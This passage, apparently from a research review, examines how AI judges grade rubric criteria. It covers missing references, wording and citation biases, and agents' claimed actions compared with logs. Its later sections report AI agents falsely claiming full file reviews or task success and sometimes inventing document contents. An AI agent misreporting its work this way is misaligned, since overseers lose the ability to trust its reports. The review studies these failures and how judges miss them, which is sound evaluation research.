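| Coding: tool use | 90.3% | 89.7% | 81.8% |
| Coding: rules | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Across all 18 judges, the weak categories were logic and facts in research, and tool use and rules in coding. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 86.0% on the requested task and 72.1% on tool use. To check a criterion about tool use, the judge may have to compare many calls and results across a transcript. These transcripts average 49,000 tokens, about seven times the length of a research report.

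The judges typically accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added requirements to the criterion. The three models in the table made largely different errors, with an average overlap of only 16.1% in research and 20.6% in coding. Taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same judge helped, especially in coding. Putting four or five coding criteria into one call made every judge tested perform worse, often by more than ten points.

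Because of the filter, RuVerBench's accuracy figures cover only criteria that people could check from the same material the judges saw. The research judges saw the question and the final report, and had to decide whether the report covered the criterion. If the criterion already contains the correct fact, the judge only has to compare two texts. The 93.8% for facts therefore does not show how well Gemini would judge a criterion such as "The growth figure is correct", which does not state the correct figure. The coding judges saw the whole transcript, so they could check what an agent had done without relying on its own account.

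If a judge has 94.7% balanced accuracy on checkable criteria and 50% on uncheckable ones, its overall balanced accuracy is about 86% when a fifth of the criteria are uncheckable and 92% when 6% are. Both figures assume that agents meet the two kinds of criteria equally often. A benchmark that removes uncheckable criteria before testing judges does not measure this loss of accuracy. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover all the ambiguity that judges face in practice.

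### Why one audit finds 6% and another 20%

Peng and colleagues audited collections of research and coding rubrics that people had already validated, while Dixit and Hosseini audited rubrics for advice to clinicians and patients, where many criteria depend on medical facts.

RuVerBench and RIFT also applied different tests. A criterion stayed in RuVerBench only if it could be answered yes or no reproducibly from the task and the output. "Totals are correct" could pass that test if the task includes the invoices, but RIFT would still class it as ungrounded. Conversely, RuVerBench's 6% includes criteria that were only ambiguous, which RIFT might put in another category.

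Finally, people judged the criteria in RuVerBench, while language models judged those in HealthBench Professional. MentalHealthBench shows that the choice of model alone can change the rate considerably. The gap between 6% and 20% is therefore weak evidence about whether physicians write worse criteria than the people who write research rubrics.

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, includes an audit that relates more directly to what a judge can check. Two auditors reviewed 180 tasks together with the evidence available to the grader, which included execution traces, service logs and snapshots of the environment. They found that the criteria were grounded in that evidence in 175 tasks (97.2%). The benchmark's developers ran the audit and had designed the criteria around those records, so the result is better evidence of what careful design can achieve than of what is typical.

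A smaller audit suggests that a first review can flag criteria that have no real problem. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) built a simulated pharmaceutical company and asked two specialists whether an agent working there could find enough evidence to meet each of 72 criteria. Seven criteria needed a further decision, and only one had a real gap, which the researchers fixed. The specialists considered the evidence available to the agent, not to the judge, but the same procedure would work for a judge. The audit of HealthBench Professional had no second review, so some of its flags may be wrong.

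| Rubrics audited | Unit counted | Who decided | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two expert-written collections (RIFT) | Rubric | Experts | 42.1% |
| Three generated collections (RIFT) | Rubric | Experts | 46.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Criterion | Majority of five models | 20.6% |
| MentalHealthBench sample | Criterion | Two models, both agreeing | 3.5% |
| RuVerBench's source collections | Criterion | Researchers | About 6% |
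| Agent tasks with logs and snapshots | Task | Two auditors | 2.8% |

### What authoring guides require

Many rubric authors already work under a rule against ungrounded criteria. *PRBench* (2025) required the finance and law experts who wrote its rubrics to include in each criterion all the information needed to score a response. The authoring guide for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, gives "Calculates the length of side AB" as an example of a bad criterion and fixes it by adding "as 12 meters".

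The rubric-writing prompt in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a study of rubrics as training rewards, requires criteria that a grader can verify without an external search. A criterion that asks for any winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics fails this rule unless it lists the three winners. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) repeats the rule and the example, and adds that a criterion about the capital of Canada should name Ottawa. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, has to skip or rephrase any criterion that demands specific names, numbers or citations if there is no source of truth for them.

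It is hard to tell how well rubric authors follow such rules. Experts who reviewed the rubrics in *PRBench* agreed on their validity in 93.9% of cases, but validity covers much more than whether a criterion is self-contained.

A criterion can also contain a wrong reference. For *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions, experts examined criteria that a model had written from memory and flagged 11% as vacuous, mistaken or unclear. Some named papers that do not exist. Such criteria look well grounded, but no grader can decide whether a response covers a nonexistent paper.

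The examples in these guides also concern facts that an author can look up in advance, so the rules do not help with the email criterion.

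## Experiments on factual claims: what judges credit without a source

When a rubric contains a criterion such as "The growth figure is correct" but doesn't give the correct figure, a text-only judge still has to return a verdict. It may recall the figure from training or work it out. It may assess whether the figure is plausible, since 8.2% is a believable growth rate for a market but 820% is not. It may also rely on how confidently the response states the figure, or on whether it cites a survey.

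Researchers can't tell from a verdict of "met" alone how the judge reached it, so they change one thing at a time, such as the tone of a response, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much an AI judge's verdicts depend on having the correct answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's 2023 accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark for chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three annotators checked each response against the reference answer and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators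 reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. The annotators had already marked these models' own responses, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: expert reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: its own answer as reference | Could not answer: expert reference |
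|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it could not answer than on questions it could. The drop was small for Yi, whose agreement was poor even on questions it could answer.

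This drop alone does not prove that missing knowledge is the cause, because questions a judge gets wrong may be hard to grade for other reasons. The last column gives better evidence, since GPT-4o's kappa on the same responses rises from 0.16 to 0.81 once it has the expert's answer. It could evidently read the responses well enough and lacked only a reference to compare them with. The smaller judge, Qwen, also did better with a reference than GPT-4o did without one, with a kappa of at least 0.54 on both groups of questions compared with at most 0.46.

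Judges that first wrote their own reference answers did not reliably do better on questions they could not answer, and sometimes did worse. In a second task, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response. On the questions GPT-4o could not answer, using its own wrong answer as the reference lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, while using an expert's reference raised it to 0.83.

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the quality of the reference, using the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Averaged over all five judges, the results were:

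| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert reference edited to contain an error | 0.21 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so an irrelevant reference was not measurably better or worse than none. A correct reference written by a model was nearly as good as an expert's. The edited references made judging clearly worse because they led judges to fail correct responses. Judges occasionally identified the error and overruled the reference, but not often enough to offset this effect. Such errors also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote the 40 references supplied with the MT-Bench questions, and 15 of them had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

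Judges also passed wrong responses more often when they had written those responses themselves, especially when they graded with no reference or with a reference they had written. This would be expected if a model tends to repeat the mistake that produced a wrong answer when it grades that answer.

These judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more accounting questions. Newer judges are therefore unreliable on fewer questions, but the problem remains on difficult benchmarks. The questions that the best models get wrong are likely to be the ones for which a judge of similar ability needs a reference.

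A stronger judge helps even less when the criterion refers to a particular document. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three judges to find claims that a source document did not support, without showing them the document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, yet all three had a balanced accuracy between 56.5% and 58.7%. (With the document, the worst of them reached 77.5%.)

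In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system under test replied that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The reply was cautious and plausible, and nothing in its wording revealed the error.

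This task is harder than judging truth in general, because a claim can be true and still be missing from the document. It is therefore closer to the criterion "The growth figure matches the supplied survey" than to "The growth figure is correct".

### A factual-accuracy criterion in a rubric

*Autorubric* includes a test of how well a judge grades factual accuracy without a reference. Its dataset, CHARM-100, consists of 100 short chatbot conversations on everyday topics such as baking, first aid and taxes. A language model wrote the conversations to match a planned mix of good and bad qualities, and 28 of the 100 responses are factually inaccurate. Some contain errors or outdated information, and others cite invented studies or laws. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, graded factual accuracy as met or unmet, along with five other criteria.

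| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate responses (72) | 70 | 2 |
| Inaccurate responses (28) | 11 | 17 |

The judge was right in 87.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.642. A judge that passed every response would have been right in 72%. The judge passed 39% of the inaccurate responses but failed only 3% of the accurate ones, for a balanced accuracy of 79%. Collot and colleagues' formula implies that a true 20-point difference in accuracy between two models would appear as a gap of about 12 points in this judge's scores.

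On factual accuracy, a second annotation of 50 conversations agreed with the original labels at a kappa of 0.62, about the same as the judge's. Some of the judge's 13 errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

The judge was lenient overall, with total scores averaging 0.17 higher than the labels implied on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy, worth 10 of the rubric's 43 points, accounts for only about 0.02 of this, because the judge passed nine more responses than it should have. Most of the excess came from graded qualities such as satisfaction, where the judge gave 61 responses the top mark, compared with 19 in the labels.

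CHARM-100 is also an easy test of recall, because most of the relevant facts about baking and first aid probably appear many times in a current model's training data.

### Confident and hedged wording

A response can state the same claim neutrally, emphatically ("I am confident that...") or with a hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."). *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that varies this wording but keeps the claim the same. In one half of the benchmark, judges saw a question, a reference answer and a response, and decided whether the response was correct. The table shows how often two of the judges marked GPT-4's answers correct.

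| Wording | Llama-3-8B: correct answers passed | Llama-3-8B: wrong answers passed | Llama-3-70B: correct answers passed | Llama-3-70B: wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95.0% | 53.2% | 94.8% | 32.1% |
| Emphatic | 90.1% | 38.4% | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| Hedged | 47.8% | 12.8% | 91.8% | 23.8% |

When the answers were hedged, the smaller judge failed more than half of the correct ones, even though it had the reference. It also failed many more of the wrong ones than it did without hedging. Hedging mainly made this judge stricter overall, since Youden's $J$, the gap between the pass rates for correct and wrong answers, fell only from 0.42 to 0.35.

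In the table, neutral answers passed most often, whether they were right or wrong, so judges were not simply rewarding confidence. Most of the five judges tested, which included GPT-4o, showed this order of preference. It also appeared in the other half of the benchmark, where judges had no reference and had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. One exception was Llama-3-70B, which passed slightly more of the wrong answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot when the wording was emphatic (28.1%) than when it was neutral (26.8%).

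Human judges based their preferences on correctness and did not react to the wording. Adding hedges to a stronger model's responses switched more than 30% of the AI judges' preferences to a weaker model. A developer who relied on such judges would penalise a model for admitting uncertainty.

Newer judges are much less swayed by confident wording, at least on questions they can answer correctly themselves. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions from TruthfulQA, a public set about common misconceptions. They rewrote each wrong answer to sound certain and each correct answer to sound unsure, then asked judges to pick the correct one. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 99.0% of the time, and the two other judges more than 92% of the time. The design has no neutral answers, so it cannot show whether emphasis still counts against a response. It also does not test questions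 the judges cannot answer themselves, where they would have little except the wording to go on.

The result also depends on the type of judge. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of responses that people had ranked and made the worse response more assertive and the better one less so. They then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that flipped. It was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10.3% for o4-mini, but 43.8% for Selene-1-Mini and 68.4% for Prometheus-7B, two small models trained specifically for judging.

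Some verdicts flipped for reasons other than wording. Across all 12 kinds of change in the study, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right. The study may also make strong judges look better than they are, because the researchers kept an altered pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better response. This removed pairs that had misled one strong judge and might have misled others.

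### Invented and irrelevant citations

Citations had a larger effect on the same new judges. Yin and colleagues again used TruthfulQA, now adding invented studies, institutional references and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and leaving the correct answers plain. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer.

| Judge | Wrong answer assertive, correct answer hedged | Wrong answer with invented citations | Invented citations, judge warned beforehand |
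|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The study has no control in which both answers are plain, so the exact effect of the citations is unknown. But both tests draw their questions from the same set, and a judge that is right 99% of the time in the first column must be able to answer most of them. Gemma did no better than chance against invented citations. Length may explain part of this, because citations make an answer longer, and Gemma was right only 76.4% of the time in a separate test with long-winded wrong answers.

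The warning told the judges that citations could mislead them but supplied no facts about the questions. Since it raised accuracy by 12 to 24 points, the judges must often have had enough information to reject the wrong answer but given the citation too much weight.

Asking Claude to review its own verdict for bias worked less well than the warning, correcting 28 of its 106 errors rather than 62. When the review failed, Claude typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still found no bias in its verdict because the answer was relevant to the question.

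Other experiments found much smaller effects. When Zhou and colleagues added authoritative references to the worse response, 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts flipped, and 5.6% of o4-mini's. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added real references from reputable sources to a model's answers. Scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not rise, and it often called the references unnecessary and deducted points.

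The type of citation may explain some of the difference. A reference added to a finished answer gives its claims little support, whereas Yin and colleagues presented a false claim as the finding of a study. An agent that invents a source for its growth figure does the same. Precise detail can also mislead a judge. *BiasScope* (2026), an automated search for judges' biases, found that Qwen3-8B tends to prefer answers that look more precise, even when the precise details are wrong.

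A judge could resist invented citations if it could recognise them, but the models tested in *GhostCite* (2026) did this badly. Thirteen models classified 100 references, half of them valid, as valid or invalid. Their accuracy averaged 38%, although they could search the web and reason before answering. Guessing would give about 50%, so either something about the references consistently misled the models or some of their replies fitted neither label. Only ERNIE scored above 50%, with 56%, and it rejected 88% of the valid references along with all 50 invalid ones.

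The text of a reference gives some evidence of whether the reference is real. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten language models and checked them against three scholarly databases. Using only the text of the references, a simple classifier separated invented ones from real ones with an AUROC of 0.876, meaning that it ranked a random invented reference as more suspicious than a random real one 87.6% of the time. For models whose citations were not in its training data, the figure was 0.834. That is good enough to decide which references to look up first, but relying on the classifier alone would leave many errors.

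People also miss invented references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a scan of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The scan found 100 invented references in more than fifty papers, each approved by three to five expert reviewers. Reviewers seldom look up every reference, so this is better evidence of how convincing the invented references are than of whether an expert could expose one.

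### Facts newer than the judge's training

A judge that relies on its training data can also fail a true claim because that data is out of date. Suppose a statistical office first reported growth of 7.6% and later revised it to 8.2%. A judge trained before the revision may fail a memo that correctly gives 8.2% and pass one that still gives 7.6%.

Few experiments directly measure the errors a judge makes when it trusts an outdated memory, but Krumdick and colleagues' edited references show what they could look like. Such a judge is much like one given a wrong reference, because both compare the response against a definite but wrong answer. The edited references made judges fail correct responses and pass few incorrect ones, so these judges did worse than judges with no reference. Similarly, a judge with no memory of a figure might do less harm than one that remembers last year's figure.

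Models have especially little information about recent publications. When the models in *GhostCite* wrote references themselves, the share of invented ones rose with the publication year and was 98.75% for references they dated to 2025. A judge with so little information about a year's literature cannot treat a source's unfamiliarity as evidence against it. Excessive suspicion leads to errors like ERNIE's rejection of valid references, although that test did not separate old references from new ones.

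Counting correct rejections can make a judge with outdated knowledge look better than it is, because a judge that fails every unfamiliar claim gets credit for the ones that are false. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of whether judges can tell if a document is current, addresses this by scoring the reason a judge gives for each finding. The researchers gave the judges a deliberately incomplete record and noted that judges can easily flag something for the wrong reason in this task.

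### Guessing or assuming compliance

Low agreement with experts does not show whether a judge guesses or assumes compliance. A judge that guesses at random passes about half of the wrong responses and one that assumes compliance passes all of them, but both have a kappa of 0. Tests with pairs of responses cannot reveal this difference, because the judge has to reject one of the two. The citation experiments by Yin and colleagues used such pairs, so they show that a judge prefers a falsehood with a citation, but not that it would mark the falsehood as correct on its own.

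Of the tests that grade one response at a time, CHARM-100 is the closest to an ordinary rubric. Gemini-3-Flash's errors on that test tended towards marking responses as compliant, but it still caught most of the inaccurate ones. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges rated single responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed when the same judge rated the same response again. However, these were ratings of general quality, and a generous rating does not necessarily mean that the judge accepted every claim.

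Some judges tend to reject claims instead of crediting them. In a later run on part of CHARM-100, Llama 3.1 8B judged factual accuracy correctly only 26.2% of the time with no worked examples in its prompt. Since most of the responses are accurate, it probably marked nearly all of them inaccurate.

Strong judges can also differ in strictness. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash graded research reports against the same criteria, producing 2,793 pairs of verdicts. They disagreed on 600, and in 452 of those Gemini passed a criterion that Claude failed. Nobody checked which judge was right, so Gemini could have been too lenient or Claude too strict.

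Assumed compliance is thus common but not universal, so developers have to measure it for the judge they use. One way is to take memos with correct growth figures, change the figure in a copy of each, and have the judge grade the two versions separately. If the judge has no information about the figures and the altered ones are equally plausible, it will pass both versions at about the same rate, and that rate shows how often it assumes compliance.

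## Claimed actions compared with logs and databases

An AI judge's training data may include a market's growth rate, but not whether an agent sent an email this morning. To test claims about actions, researchers compare the agent's final report with a record of the run. A report is an overclaim if the agent's transcript shows that it did not do the work it reports. A claim of completion is a false success if the final state of a database or file system shows that the task is incomplete. If a judge assumes that reported actions took place, agents' scores become more inflated as such reports become more common.

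### File reviews that agents did not finish

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured false reports with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files. The tasks were to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet mathematical proofs, audit a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration and advise on the release of a payments service. The tools worked and the files fitted in each model's context window, so an agent could have read everything. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

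Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched each transcript and counted a file as touched if the agent's tools had returned at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They admitted the gap in 152 of these runs, did not mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a full review in 409 (52.8% of the 774). Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it omits or denies the gap, which happened in 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

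The table shows the results for six of the models as shares of all their runs.

| Model | Every file touched | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
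| All twelve models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't report the gap. A judge that assumes compliance would probably pass both reports that contain false claims and reports that omit the gap.

Suppose a rubric contains the criterion "The agent read every file", and a text-only judge marks it as met unless the agent reports a gap. If agents that touched every file never reported a gap, this judge would be right about all 366 complete runs but only 152 of the 774 incomplete ones. Its accuracy would be 45% and its balanced accuracy 60%.

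Smyth and colleagues also planted between one and four defects in each collection. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not, so the misses came largely from unread evidence rather than from the false claim itself. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that some files still needed a review.

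Dividing the work among subagents, which are additional agents that each take on part of a task, did not make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them increased the share of runs in which agents touched every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

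The program gave the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, a list of touched and untouched files, so the judge did not have to work out what the agents had read. It compared this list with the final reply and any saved report to sort the reports into categories. OverclaimBench therefore measures how honestly agents report their work, not whether an ordinary judge would notice a false report.

The 67.9% figure comes from long, demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

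### False reports in everyday use

Developers sometimes discover that a coding agent's report is false as soon as they try the result. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed episodes that the log did not support. Two experts then reviewed a sample of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of the sample genuine.

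In 22.58% of the 16,118 remaining episodes, the agent reported its own work inaccurately. It might say that a feature worked or that a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that this was false.

This comes to about 18 episodes per 100 sessions, although one session can contain several. The count excludes false reports that developers missed or silently fixed, and it covers only developers who published their logs.

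Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes over time, while the overall rate of episodes fell. The rising share is weak evidence that agents are becoming less honest, because command-line sessions became more common in later months and have a higher share of inaccurate reports than sessions in code editors (26.66% against 20.36%). Within each group, the increase was not statistically significant.

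AI developers also track false reports. Anthropic used a classifier to flag reinforcement learning episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 on tasks that several models shared.

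These rates are far below those on OverclaimBench, where Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its runs, compared with a rate of 0.20% across its full training mix. The tasks are very different, and Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it may miss many others. The classifier is more useful for comparing models on the same tasks than for estimating how often they make false reports.

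Anthropic also scores about 4,100 simulated sessions per model for "false completion claims", which are claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than earlier models, but another Claude model was the judge.

For a third measure, a model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

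Fable 5's rate ranges from 0.20% to 39% across these tests, so a developer cannot use the rate from one setting to estimate the error from assuming compliance in another.

### Claims of success compared with the final state

A transcript may show that an agent attempted an action but not whether it worked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state on two benchmarks.

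The first was τ²-bench, whose customer-service tasks cover airlines, retail and telecom. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families from its public leaderboard. The benchmark's program had compared each run's final state with the correct one and marked 1,730 runs as failed.

To find the false successes among these failures, Advani searched each agent's last message for set phrases. "Successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of completion, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person counted as an admission of failure. Advani classified messages with only claims as false successes (616), those with only admissions as honest failures (753), and those with both or neither as ambiguous (361).

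Phrase matching is crude, but its labels matched human labels in 91.5% of 200 runs (kappa 0.86). The comparison excluded messages labelled ambiguous, some of which may also be false successes.

The 616 false successes are 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, 93% of the claims were true, so a judge that believed every claim would be 93% accurate without detecting any of the false ones.

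The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, without checking the database.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by domain. It was 45% in the airline domain and 47% in retail, where only the agent can change the records, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also act and verify the state. An agent may be less likely to claim success when the customer can see that the problem remains, or the customer may object before the conversation ends.

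This difference is only suggestive, because the 3% represents just 15 cases and telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways. Advani treats the effect of a second party as a hypothesis. A causal test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can see the state.

On the second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents carry out tasks in personal apps for email, payments and shopping. An agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so Advani did not need to search for phrases. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded them, along with runs that ended without a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent wrote "success".

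The two included designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. Both designs ran on older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so this rate is weak evidence about current agents.

An agent that makes a false report sometimes also leaves false evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not download a document because the tool was unavailable. Some invented the contents, saved them as a file and reported success. A check that only confirms the file exists would pass such a run.

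### Judges that see only the report

These studies used logs and databases to find the false reports. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, shows what can happen when a judge has neither. GroundEval tests agents that answer questions from a company's tickets, messages and documents. A program scores both the answer and the trajectory, meaning the searches and documents in the tool record. Its questions fall into three tracks:

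- Silence: did something fail to happen? Before an agent reports that nobody wrote a review of an incident, it must search the places where such a review would be.
- Perspective: what could a particular employee have known on a given date? A report from 12 March cannot support an answer about 5 March, and neither can a document the employee had no permission to open.
- Counterfactual: would one event have happened without another? The records must connect the two events, for example through a shared ticket number. One event following another is not enough.

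The program combines the two scores as follows:

$$S = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{trajectory}})(1-v)^2$$

The trajectory weight $w_t$ is 0.7 for Silence, 0.6 for Perspective and 0.5 for Counterfactual, and the answer weight $w_a$ is $1 - w_t$. The violation rate $v$ reflects tool calls that crossed a limit on access or time. At a violation rate of 25%, the agent keeps 56% of its score. An agent that answers correctly can therefore still lose most of its points if it used forbidden documents or never looked in the required places.

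In one Silence question, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether a company wiki page involving an employee named Jamie had been created on a certain date. The agent replied that no such page existed and cited a meeting and a different page. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. The agent scored 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its trajectory, for a combined score of 0.191.

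Flynt gave the question and the agent's written reply to two judges, without the correct answer or the tool record. Kimi-K2.6 scored the reply 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity on that date, although its only evidence of this check was the agent's reply.

Flynt selected this single case, so it does not show how often judges make this mistake. A reference stating that the page existed would have been enough for a judge to fail this answer. The tool record matters more when an agent correctly says that something does not exist but has not looked for it.

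GroundEval's wider results are also hard to interpret. On the Silence questions, the agent's average answer score was 0.359 with search tools, while the same model scored 0.487 without them. Perhaps incomplete searches led the agent to deny that things existed, as in the wiki case. The test covers 96 questions about one simulated company.

### Judges that see the tool records

Advani tested whether judges fail only because they lack evidence, in which case tool records should solve most of the problem. The test used 295 runs from τ²-bench, split roughly equally among false successes, true successes and honest failures. Five models judged whether the agent had completed the task and rated their confidence.

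Each judge worked under five conditions. In the basic condition, it saw the whole run, including tool calls and results. In the others, it saw the run without the agent's closing message, saw it without any of the agent's messages to the customer, received a checklist, or was told to go through the run turn by turn. Three judges also received the benchmark's task specification, which lists the expected actions.

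The table gives each judge's AUROC for telling false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Whole run and checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
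| No agent messages | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Whole run, turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Whole run and task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No score was above 0.65, and many were close to chance. The judges could see what the tools had returned, and those with the task specification could compare the agent's actions with the expected ones. Missing evidence therefore only partly explains why judges overlook false successes.

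It may still have played a role. Advani shortened each tool result to 300 characters for the classifiers in the same study. If the judges received runs in the same format, they may have lacked details they needed.

Advani's main explanation is that judges trust confident closing language. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 rated runs that ended in an admission as more likely to have failed than runs that ended in a claim of success, whatever the actual outcome. The average gap was between 0.27 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

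The closing message cannot be the whole explanation, because removing it raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Judges still rated honest failures worse than false successes when they saw none of the agent's messages. The tool records of the two groups may differ, for instance because an agent that admits failure has often made fewer changes.

In a small experiment to isolate the effect of wording, Advani took runs in which an agent had honestly reported failure and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 runs (24%). *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a controlled study of web agents, likewise found that judges often gave more weight to an agent's narration than to the recorded screens.

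Advani tested three judges with three prompts on AppWorld. The judges saw only the agent's sequence of calls to the apps, sometimes with the task and a checklist. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed the task, then measured how well their answers separated 100 false successes from 100 honest failures. The highest AUROC was 0.54, but this is limited evidence against the judges because all 200 runs had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

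The τ²-bench result is more informative, but its judges are old by late-2026 standards. Newer judges did well on RuVerBench's filtered criteria when given full transcripts. Mohammadi's judge also did well once it was given every step, but each faulty run in that test contained a single inserted fault. Natural failures may be harder to find, particularly when the fault is a missing action.

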